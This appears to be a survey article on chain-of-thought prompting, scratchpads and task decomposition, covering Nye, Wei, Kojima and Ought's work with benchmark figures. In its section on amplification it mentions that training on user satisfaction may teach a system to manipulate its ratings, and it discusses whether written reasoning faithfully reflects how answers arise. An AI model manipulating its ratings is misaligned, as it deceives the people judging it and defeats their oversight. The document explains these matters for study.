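# Chain-of-thought prompting and language model cascades: task decomposition run by language models

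## Prompts, model calls and the older idea of delegating subquestions

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write intermediate steps in ordinary language before it answers a question. A language model cascade spreads such steps over several runs of a model, and an ordinary program passes text from one run to the next. Researchers developed both in 2021 and 2022, after finding that models solved harder problems when they wrote out their working. Understanding these techniques requires a fairly exact picture of how a model turns text into more text. It also requires some familiarity with an older proposal for answering hard questions by delegating parts of them, which came from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

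### One token at a time

A language model takes in a text, called its context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. In their running example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

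The probabilities come from a neural network, which computes a score *u* for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w)=\frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The four words in the example have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. If they were the whole vocabulary, the formula would give the probabilities above.

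A forward pass is one run of the network, from the context to probabilities for the next token. Most large language models are Transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). These models process text through a stack of layers, and the computation at each position can use earlier positions but not later ones. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96. It uses the same 96 layers to predict the next token whether that token completes a cliché or begins the answer to a long sum.

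A forward pass yields probabilities for one token only. To get a longer text, software picks a token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. If it picks "all", the next context is "So long and thanks for all", and now "the" has a probability of 0.77. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write in this form:

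$$P(x_1 \ldots x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just generated. The loop never revises a token, so an early mistake stays in the context and later tokens depend on it. Correct intermediate results also stay in the context, and the techniques of 2021 and 2022 make use of this.

A call is one complete run of this loop, in which a text goes in and a continuation comes out. The weights, the numbers that training set inside the network, stay the same from call to call, so one call passes nothing to another unless someone copies text from the first into the context of the second. The context also has a maximum size. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, a few pages of English, while current models can take in tens or hundreds of thousands.

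Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so in the example it writes "all" every time, and the same context always leads to the same text. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so over a hundred runs "all" would come up about 44 times and "the" about 33. A setting called the temperature divides the scores before the softmax. Lowering it brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, and raising it does the opposite. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95.

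In open-ended writing, the most probable text is often terrible. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A search for the most probable continuation ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university, and plain sampling produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They blamed the gibberish on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to derail a text, and they proposed sampling only from the most probable tokens. Researchers still often use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, for questions with one right answer. When they sample instead, a second call with the same prompt may produce a different reasoning trace (any written record of intermediate steps).

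### Steering a model by example

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model. Prompting works because answers are probable continuations of questions. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the token "Charles" is likely, and once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" is likely too. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples before the question. For arithmetic, Brown and colleagues used examples such as "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124." followed by a new sum without its answer.

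Examples in a prompt often help by showing the model what sort of answer to give. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, from which it could infer that the answer was a single word. Jurafsky and Martin note that even examples with wrong answers can improve performance, and they think examples help mainly by demonstrating the task and its format.

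Unlike few-shot prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A developer continues training the model on examples of one task, typically thousands of them, and the prompt then doesn't need to contain any. Sometimes a small set is enough. Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 374 short programming problems, which raised the share of new problems the models solved by about 10 percentage points for most model sizes.

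The version of GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues tested had been trained only to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages of training that developers now add: instruction tuning, alignment with human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which trains a model to reason. The models tested in 2020 and 2021 had less of this further training than those in use today.

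### Fluent text and failed sums

Even so, the raw systems wrote well. Brown and colleagues showed about 80 people in the United States short news articles, some by journalists and some by GPT-3, and asked which were which. The participants were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

The same model could not reliably add. With a few examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit sum right and 80.2% of three-digit sums, but only about 25% of four-digit sums and 9 or 10% of five-digit sums. On problems that combined two operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5), it got 21.3% right. Memorization cannot account for the successes, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems. Many of the wrong answers had a missing carry, which suggested to Brown and colleagues that the model was attempting the calculation and dropping a step.

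Tokenization was part of the trouble. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) points out that a fixed vocabulary splits long numbers at unpredictable places, so the digits of two numbers may not line up. But this cannot be the whole explanation. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) put a space between digits so that each had its own token, and fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on sums of up to eight digits. The models that had to give the sum directly still failed.

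Austin and colleagues found a similar split in code. They asked a model with 137 billion parameters to write short Python functions from descriptions of about a sentence, and for 59.6% of the problems at least one of 80 sampled programs passed the tests. When they gave the model correct programs and asked what each would return for a particular input, it was right 16.4% of the time from the code alone, and no version of the prompt got it above 29%. The writing and prediction scores aren't directly comparable, because the model had 80 attempts at each writing problem but only one, with greedy decoding, at each prediction. Comparing prompts within the prediction task avoids that problem. A prompt with two sample inputs and outputs and no code reached 27.2%, and adding the code, which fully determines the answer, raised the score only to 28.8%.

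Nye and colleagues attribute these failures at least partly to the forward pass. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot spend more computation on a harder problem before it starts to answer. For example, the answer to 29 + 57 begins with 8 only because 9 + 7 carries a 1, so a model that answers directly must work out the carry in the same pass that produces the first digit. Longer numbers can have longer chains of carries, but the model has no more layers to work through them. Programs pose the same difficulty. One of the team's examples starts with 8 and doubles it twice in a loop. A person would write down 16 and then 32, but a model that must give the output immediately cannot write down intermediate results.

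They addressed this by letting the model write its intermediate results into its own context, where it could use them in later steps. Five years later, the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the method as a way to "offload multi-step computation into observable tokens". Because the tokens are observable, a person can read them too, which is a second advantage.

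### Delegation as a way to supervise

Alignment researchers had their own reason to care about splitting problems into steps. Training a system requires some way to judge its output, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks that no person can judge well, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Training on a convenient substitute, such as user satisfaction, may teach a system to manipulate its ratings. In their proposal, iterated amplification, a person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round. Christiano and his colleagues hoped this would let people supervise answers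 that are too hard to check whole, as long as a person can handle each small step.

Repeating this delegation without end leads to HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person answers questions with access to a machine that imitates that same person with the same access. Ought, a research nonprofit, tried to find out how much thinking could be done this way. The thought experiment in its *Factored Cognition* starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. The question is how much the whole tree of copies could work out if that person could hand tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes and 100 assistants of its own. Ought's practical aim was to record deliberation as many small tasks, each with a narrow context, and to train models to imitate what people did in them.

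Evidence that people can work this way came slowly and was mixed. As of July 2018, Ought had run only informal trials with a single user (Ought, 2018). A proper experiment on checking arguments followed in January 2020 (Ought, 2020). Experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and made claims about them, some true and some false, supported by subclaims and quotations. Other experts picked quotations that counted against each argument. Judges then rated single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument, and a claim passed only if every step did.

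Judges who saw a bare claim did no better than chance. When judges saw the fullest arguments and Ought used cautious cutoffs, 11 of 49 claims passed. Ten of those were true, but 14 other true claims failed. Ought chose those cutoffs after seeing the data, and under other settings overall accuracy fell from 69% to below 60%. Judges also disagreed a great deal about the same step.

One of the false claims shows a drawback of narrow contexts. The claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Elsewhere the review made it clear that they were older, but that information was scattered through the text and no short quotation could convey it, so a judge who saw only the quotations had little chance of catching the error.

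Amplification used decomposition to train a model. Christiano and colleagues discarded the tree of subquestions after training and expected that the finished model would generally not follow it. Chain-of-thought prompts and cascades use the steps when the model answers. Someone writes a breakdown into a prompt, or has the model produce one, and the model works through it to reach the answer. Ought moved in this direction too, and in September 2022 it released a Python library for writing programs out of language model calls.

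In HCH, each subquestion goes to a separate imitation of a person, which returns an answer. When someone writes a decomposition as a prompt and a model runs it in a single call, one network handles every step in one context. The model may write a subquestion, its answer and a conclusion in order, but the conclusion may or may not depend on the earlier lines. Faithfulness is the degree to which a written trace reflects what produced the answer, and a reader cannot determine it from the trace alone.

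## Scratchpads: training a model to write out its working

In November 2021 Nye and colleagues at Google and MIT published a simple way to get intermediate results into a model's context. They kept the network's architecture and changed its training text. An ordinary training example for addition pairs a problem with its answer. Theirs put the working between the two, inside a pair of tags, and they called this text a scratchpad. The model learns to predict the working and the answer from the problem. At test time it gets only the problem and generates the rest in one call.

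Models had written explanations before, with mixed results. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues collected about 100,000 five-option algebra questions with written solutions. Standard networks trained to write the solution before choosing an option scored about 20%, no better than chance, while a network that could also call exact arithmetic operations as it wrote reached 36.4%. In *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested whether networks could judge if one sentence follows from another. When one network wrote an explanation and a second judged from the explanation alone, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%, although more of the explanations were sound. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), a version of GPT-2 scored 6.9% on competition problems when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote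 a full solution first.

People had written those explanations in their own way and could skip as much as they liked in a single step. The scratchpads of Nye and colleagues spelled out an algorithm, so each line followed mechanically from the one before.

### Adding 29 and 57

For the sum 29 + 57, the text between the tags is:

```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
```

The first line copies the problem and sets the carry, C, to 0. On the second line the model adds the units, 9 + 7 = 16, so it puts a 6 after the comma, records a carry of 1 and drops the two digits it has used. On the third line it adds 2, 5 and the carry, puts the resulting 8 in front of the 6 and resets the carry to 0. No digits remain to add, so on the fourth line it puts the last carry in front of the result. It then writes the answer, 8 6, after the closing tag.

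The carry is now in the context before the model writes the 8. Each line requires one column of addition and some copying, and a longer sum takes more lines of the same kind.

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of one to eight digits. They tested the models on 10,000 other sums of those lengths, and on 1,000 sums each of nine and ten digits. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads solved the sums of one to eight digits. On the longer sums, the models trained to answer directly failed completely, while the accuracy of the scratchpad models rose steadily with size.

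That last result suggested that the models had learned a method they could extend to longer problems, but a follow-up by some of the same researchers found evidence against this. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models with scratchpads on two simple tasks, which were deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and finding the final value in a chain of true-or-false assignments. The models did very well at the lengths they had trained on and badly at longer ones. With longer bit strings even the early steps went wrong, apparently because the model had not learned to pick out the right bit among so many others. Success in going from eight digits to ten is therefore weak evidence that a model can go to fifty. Prompting with a few worked examples and no fine-tuning worked noticeably better on longer problems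 than fine-tuning did.

### How small the steps have to be

The second task was evaluating polynomials of degree three or less. For −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the scratchpad lists the value of each term on its own line (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total, 5. With four worked examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters got 8.8% of the problems right when it answered directly and 20.1% with the scratchpad. A model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 polynomials, got 31.8% right when it answered directly and 50.7% with the scratchpad.

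Half the answers were still wrong, perhaps partly because the steps were too large. The scratchpad gives each term a single line, so at x = 9 the model must go from −7x² to −567 without first writing 9² = 81.

*Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (Recchia, 2021) had shown two months earlier how much the choice of steps can matter. The task was to find the remainder in a long division, and the training set was only 200 worked examples. A small model trained on the answers alone got 1.8% right. Examples that showed each digit being written on a grid didn't help (1.0%). Adding explicit moves to look back at particular digits raised the score to 60.2%, and adding short notes, such as which of two digits was larger, raised it to 81.8%. A separate script helped the model by correcting it whenever it misread a digit it had already written on the grid.

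### Tracing a program

For addition and polynomials, the researchers had to devise the steps themselves. Python programs offered a way around this, because the software that runs a program can also record what happens at each line. Nye and colleagues trained models to reproduce this record, called an execution trace, which alternates between the line that has just run and the values of the variables afterwards. The program that doubles 8 twice, for example, keeps the number in `v0` and counts the remaining rounds of its loop in `v4`. The body of its trace runs as follows:

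| Line executed | Variables afterwards |
|---|---|
| `v0 += 0` | v0 = 8 |
| `v4 = 2` | v0 = 8, v4 = 2 |
| `while v4 > 0:` | v0 = 8, v4 = 2 |
| `v4 -= 1` | v0 = 8, v4 = 1 |
| `v0 *= 2` | v0 = 16, v4 = 1 |
| `while v4 > 0:` | v0 = 16, v4 = 1 |
| `v4 -= 1` | v0 = 16, v4 = 0 |
| `v0 *= 2` | v0 = 32, v4 = 0 |
| `while v4 > 0:` | v0 = 32, v4 = 0 |
| `return v0` | output = 32 |

The model has to predict both columns, so it must work out what each line does to the variables and which line runs next, including whether the loop repeats.

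The team first tried this with the 137-billion-parameter model on 200 artificial programs built from small numbers, loops and conditions. With three example traces in the prompt, the model scored 26.5%, compared with 11% when it answered directly. After fine-tuning on 400 such programs, it scored 41.5% with traces and 20% when it answered directly.

The 26.5% result depends on a change to the scoring rule. In the last line of a trace, the model kept writing the name `v0` instead of the required `output`, and it would have scored roughly zero under the original rule. Nye and colleagues decided to accept the right value under the wrong name. That seems fair, since only the label was wrong, but they made the change after seeing the results. The fine-tuned model did not need this change.

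The harder test used MBPP, the short Python problems from the study by Austin and colleagues, with three sample inputs for each program. A problem counted as solved only if the model got all three outputs right. With only the 374 training problems to learn from, the model scored 5.1% with a scratchpad and 10.3% with direct answers.

To get more training data, the researchers then had the model write 80 programs for each training problem, threw out the ones that crashed, and traced the rest. They kept programs that solved the problem incorrectly, because the traces were still accurate records of what those programs did. Later they added about 670,000 traces of programs that people had submitted to coding sites, and about 9 million single lines of code, each with the values of its variables before and after it ran.

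| Training data | Direct: problems solved | Scratchpad: problems solved | Scratchpad: single outputs right | Scratchpad: traces exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374 problems | 10.3% | 5.1% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| plus 17,000 generated programs | 5.1% | 17.3% | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| plus submitted programs and single lines | no result | 26.6% | 46.0% | 41.9% |

The best scratchpad score, 26.6%, is well above the best direct score, 10.3%, but the direct model never trained on the two largest sets. The middle row gives a fairer comparison, although the direct model did worse there than it had with less data. All the scores are for the 212 of 500 test problems whose traces were short enough for the model to write. Training on traces also reduced the share of programming problems for which the model could write a working program, from 62% to 54%.

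The last two columns bear on whether a model's written working shows how it reached its answer. With the smallest training set, the model gave the right output for 24.6% of inputs, but only 6.7% of its traces were entirely correct, so nearly three quarters of its right answers followed working that contained a mistake. With the largest training set, that proportion fell to about one in eleven. A reader who checked only the answers would miss these mistakes.

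### Why the working helps

Nye and colleagues gave four reasons to expect an improvement. The model gets extra computation, and it can look up earlier results in its context. Writing a result down also makes it exact. Small numerical errors can build up inside a network from one stage of a computation to the next, but once the model has written a 6, the next step starts from exactly 6. Finally, people who read the working can spot a common mistake and change the format to prevent it.

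Another possible explanation is that the steps make better training data. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of grade-school word problems when trained to write full solutions, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. The model trained on full solutions saw more informative examples and could also write out its working at test time, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

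Nye and colleagues tested whether scratchpad training still helps with addition when the model no longer writes out its working. They trained a model with scratchpads and then fine-tuned it again to give the sum directly. It did no better than a model trained without scratchpads, which suggests that the benefit comes from having the working in the context while the model produces its answer.

The switch to direct answers may have been too sudden. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained a small version of GPT-2 to write out long multiplication, then kept training it while removing the steps a few tokens at a time. The final model multiplied two nine-digit numbers without written steps and was right 99% of the time. The same model, trained directly on the answers, scored zero. The order of training had mattered in earlier work too. Zaremba and Sutskever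 (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, used a progression from easier to harder examples to teach an older kind of network to add nine-digit numbers directly, with 99% accuracy.

Deng and colleagues' method worked less well on word problems. There, Mistral 7B, a larger model, scored 68% with written steps, 51% after the researchers removed them, and 38% if it had never trained on them. Still, a model can learn from written steps and later do at least some of the same work without writing it out, which matters for supervising models by reading what they write.

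### Longer traces and learned working

The models in the 2021 experiments could generate at most 512 tokens, so more than half of the MBPP test problems had to be left out. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, repeated the method with a limit of 8,192 tokens and more than 1.5 million recorded program runs. On a test of short Python functions, a model with 8 billion parameters predicted 49.3% of outputs correctly without a scratchpad and 78.7% with one.

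Very long programs remained a problem because a trace grows with every line that runs. The researchers also tried keeping only the current values of the variables, which the model updates at each step without seeing earlier steps. This worked on runs of up to 14,000 steps, but on the short functions its accuracy was 73.3%, lower than with the full trace.

A longer context window does not prevent or correct errors within the steps. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* points out that a scratchpad stores intermediate results but has no way to check that each one follows from the last.

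Nye and colleagues most wanted to remove the need for someone to supply the steps. They proposed reinforcement learning, in which a model would get a reward for each correct answer, and a larger one if it used fewer scratchpad tokens, without being told what to write. They hoped the model would learn a general skill, so that practice at long addition might help with polynomials. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since become central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

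Meta trained its Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), on execution traces of more than 120 million Python functions and later used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason in ordinary language. Before the reinforcement learning, it predicted the outputs of short functions better by writing a trace (87.3%) than by reasoning in words (83.3%). Afterwards the trace scored 87.7% and the reasoning 94.3%, though the reasoning used more than twice as many tokens. Anyone can check a trace line by line by running the program, but the reasoning can't be checked this way.

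## Chain-of-thought prompting: eliciting steps by example

Scratchpads worked best after fine-tuning, which took hundreds or thousands of worked examples in a format that someone had to devise for each task. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google got a model to write out its steps without further training. They put eight examples in the prompt, with the steps written as ordinary English sentences.

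In standard few-shot prompting, each example consists of a question and its answer. Wei and colleagues added a chain of thought between the two. In one of their examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. The standard version gives only the answer, 11, while theirs first includes the steps: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.

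The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After the standard example, it answered 27. After the example with a chain, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The model writes the chain and then the answer in a single call.

The team wrote the eight examples by hand and used them for four different sets of math word problems. A fifth set was multiple choice and needed different examples.

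### Harder problems and larger models

The hardest of the five sets was GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues had published three months earlier. Its 8,500 grade-school problems each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, so a solver has to work out that she baked 8 dozen, that this makes 96 cookies, and that each person gets 6. A bright middle school student should be able to solve all of the problems.

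When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 7,500 of these problems, it solved about a third of the rest. They estimated, by an admittedly naive extrapolation from smaller models, that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80%, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. They reached 55% by training a second model to pick the best of 100 sampled solutions to each problem.

Wei and colleagues got these results with eight examples:

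| Model | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters (Google) | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, tuned to follow instructions (OpenAI) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex, a model for writing code (OpenAI) | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| PaLM, 540 billion (Google) | 17.9% | 56.9% |

PaLM is three times the size of GPT-3, so comparing its score with GPT-3's 55%, which it narrowly beat, is not like-for-like. But size alone does not explain the result, because PaLM solved only 17.9% without chains. Self-consistency, which samples many chains and takes the most common answer, later raised PaLM's score to 74.4%.

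The same prompt did not help small models and sometimes made them worse. LaMDA with 8 billion parameters fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, and GPT-3 with 6.7 billion fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. These models wrote fluent chains that made no sense. Wei and colleagues concluded that chains help only at around 100 billion parameters, but in their own table PaLM with 62 billion parameters rose from 9.6% to 29.9%.

They also read 45 mistakes made by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. In 20 the model had misunderstood the question, and in 18 it had left out a step. For example, when asked how many 6-inch pieces a 4-foot wire makes, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted the feet to inches first and got 8.

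The threshold has since moved a long way, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to better methods and to fine-tuning for chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found that chains of thought raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model across 25 tasks from 46% to 69%.

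Chains of thought helped little on problems with a single step. On the SingleOp problems, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without chains, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with them. Both models had little room to improve, but LaMDA had more and still gained only 3 points, from 73.2% to 76.2%. On MultiArith, where problems take several steps, LaMDA rose from 7.6% to 44.9% and PaLM from 42.2% to 94.7%.

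Chain-of-thought prompting also worked on problems longer than the examples, but accuracy fell as the problems got longer. In one test, PaLM had to join the last letters of the words in a name, and the examples all used two-word names. It was almost perfect on two words and scored 94.8% on three and 63.0% on four. Without chains of thought, it got none of the longer names right.

### Equations, dots and late explanations

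With chain-of-thought prompting, the model sets up the sum and produces more tokens before it answers, and the prompt contains more text about arithmetic. Wei and colleagues used three altered prompts to test separately whether each of these changes explains the improvement. The table gives LaMDA's scores on GSM8K, MAWPS (an easier collection of word problems) and the last-letter task.

| What the examples showed | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters |
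|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 50.1% | not tested |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% |
| Answer, then chain of thought | 6.1% | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 14.3% | 57.9% | 77.5% |

Prompting for the equation alone helped on easier problems, where the equation follows directly from the question, but not on GSM8K. This suggests that chains do more than produce the right equation. In one GSM8K problem, Mike scores 4 points at ping pong in 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. With equations only, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. The expression equals 9, which is the right answer, so LaMDA would have answered correctly despite this mistake if it had done the arithmetic right. With a chain, the model worked out 5 points for the second period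 and added them to the first 4.

The dots test whether extra computation is enough to improve answers. The model had to write as many dots as there were characters in the equation, so it ran more forward passes before answering but recorded nothing useful. Its scores stayed near the baseline, so extra tokens alone don't explain the improvement from chain-of-thought prompting, at least for a model not trained to use dots.

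In the third test, the examples contained the same chains, but after the answers. If the chains worked by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, they should still have helped, but they did not. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that the sequence of steps does more than activate knowledge. The test supports the narrower conclusion that the model has to write its own chain before the answer. A chain written there could still help partly by recalling a fact. One of the team's examples, on whether a pear would sink in water, starts by stating the density of a pear.

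The exact wording of the chains mattered little for arithmetic. Two other members of the team wrote their own chains for the same eight questions, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K. Other tasks were more sensitive to wording. The model's score on tracking whether a coin was still heads up after several people each flipped it or left it alone ranged from 71.4% to 99.6%, depending on who had written the chains. For reversing a list of five items, two team members could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

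### Right answers and right steps

Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's chains that had led to right answers on GSM8K and judged 48 of them correct in logic and arithmetic, though their appendix gives the number as 49. In one exception, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the task is to find how many are still sunbathing. LaMDA calculated that 12 were swimming and 12 were in the cave, then gave 12 as the answer without subtracting. Of 50 chains that led to wrong answers, 46% needed only minor corrections and 54% had serious errors.

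Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) drew a different conclusion from the same paper, writing in *Selection-Inference* that its traces are "often wrong even when the final answer is correct" and pointing to the examples in the appendix. For GSM8K the counts do not support "often", though the marking was generous. One chain that passed had guests eating 14 slices of pie and leaving 26, when they had eaten 26 and left 14. By a stricter count in the same appendix, 43 of the 50 chains were as good as a person's solution. The sample also came from the 14% of problems that LaMDA could solve, which were presumably the easier ones.

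Creswell and colleagues' argument is stronger for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, because a model can easily pick the right option by luck. Wei and colleagues themselves expected bad chains to reach right answers much more often on such questions.

Even if all 50 chains had been flawless, this would not prove that the steps produced the answers. When the model writes its answer, its context contains both the question and the chain, and nothing forces it to use the chain. PaLM solves 94% of SingleOp problems without any steps, so a chain it writes for one of them can be correct without affecting the answer.

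The answer-first test is better evidence than the hand check because it measured the effect of a change. LaMDA's score on GSM8K fell by more than half when the answer came before the chain, so the chains must have contributed to many of its right answers, but the test doesn't show which ones. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the problems directly and 14.3% with chains, so it might have solved up to 45% of the problems it solved with chains without them. To find out whether a chain contributed to a particular answer, researchers have to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes, as some later did.

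### A single sentence instead of examples

People had been prompting GPT-3 to work through problems in steps since 2020. One Twitter user did this in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, by leading the model through math problems in dialogue. Reynolds and McDonell built on such experiments in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), arguing that a well-chosen phrase could often replace examples, since examples mainly specify the task. One phrase they used was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

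When they used the phrase to ask for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x · x, GPT-3 wrote out some steps and got 27. The right answer is 81, since f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 81. They did not measure how often the phrase led to correct answers.

The order matters because if a model gives its answer before it reasons, the reasoning only rationalizes a choice already made. As this argument predicts, Wei and colleagues' answer-first prompt performed about the same as standard prompting.

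In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used no examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." Their method calls the model twice. In the first call, the model continues from that sentence and writes its reasoning. In the second, it receives the question, the reasoning and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and fills in the answer.

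With the instruction-tuned GPT-3, the score on MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight examples without chains gave only 15.6% on GSM8K, and eight with chains gave 48.7%, so one sentence achieved most of the gain. It suggests that the model could already write useful steps and that the examples mostly told it to do so. The choice of sentence mattered a good deal, as these MultiArith scores show:

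| Start of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| No added sentence | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

The sentence did not help with common sense, and the score on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model reasoned sensibly about exercise, diet and sleep but then chose three of the five options instead of one. In arithmetic, it sometimes reached the right answer, then kept going and changed it to a wrong one.

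On StrategyQA, a second commonsense test, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting depended on the wording of the direct prompt used as the baseline. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 54.8%, against 12.7% for the original direct prompt. When Kojima and colleagues changed the direct prompt to end with "The answer is", it scored 54.3%.

### Math, logic and not much else

By 2024 researchers were using chain of thought for a wide range of tasks. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) went through 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chains of thought with direct answers. On average, chains added 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with chains. The team did not count this gain as a success because chains use more computation.

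Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments with 14 models and 20 sets of questions. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but there was little or no gain on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Outside math, they found no feature that predicted when a chain of thought would help.

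Even where chains help, the model may not need all those words. Mehrafarin and Konstas took a model that was about to answer directly and rotated one of its hidden states (the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token) once, towards a direction they had worked out separately for each question. Llama 3.1 then got 85% right, compared with 69% with chains, and used a tenth of the tokens. This method can't be applied directly to new problems, because they built each direction from internal states that they already knew would lead to the right answer. But the result suggests that a small change inside the network can sometimes replace a long chain.

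### From a prompt to a trained habit

Prompting draws on the ability a model already has, but training can improve that ability. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own chains of thought that reached correct answers. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called this an extension of the "think step by step" trick.

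Asking models like these for steps adds little. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 doctoral-level science questions to eight models, 25 times each. Among non-reasoning models, "Think step by step" improved the average by 13.5% for Gemini Flash 2.0 and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, compared with a prompt that demanded a bare answer. It also made some models less consistent, and Gemini Pro 1.5 got far fewer questions right on all 25 tries. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini improved by about 3%, Gemini Flash 2.5 got slightly worse, and all three took 20% to 80% longer. Meincke and colleagues also found that many recent models write out steps without being asked.

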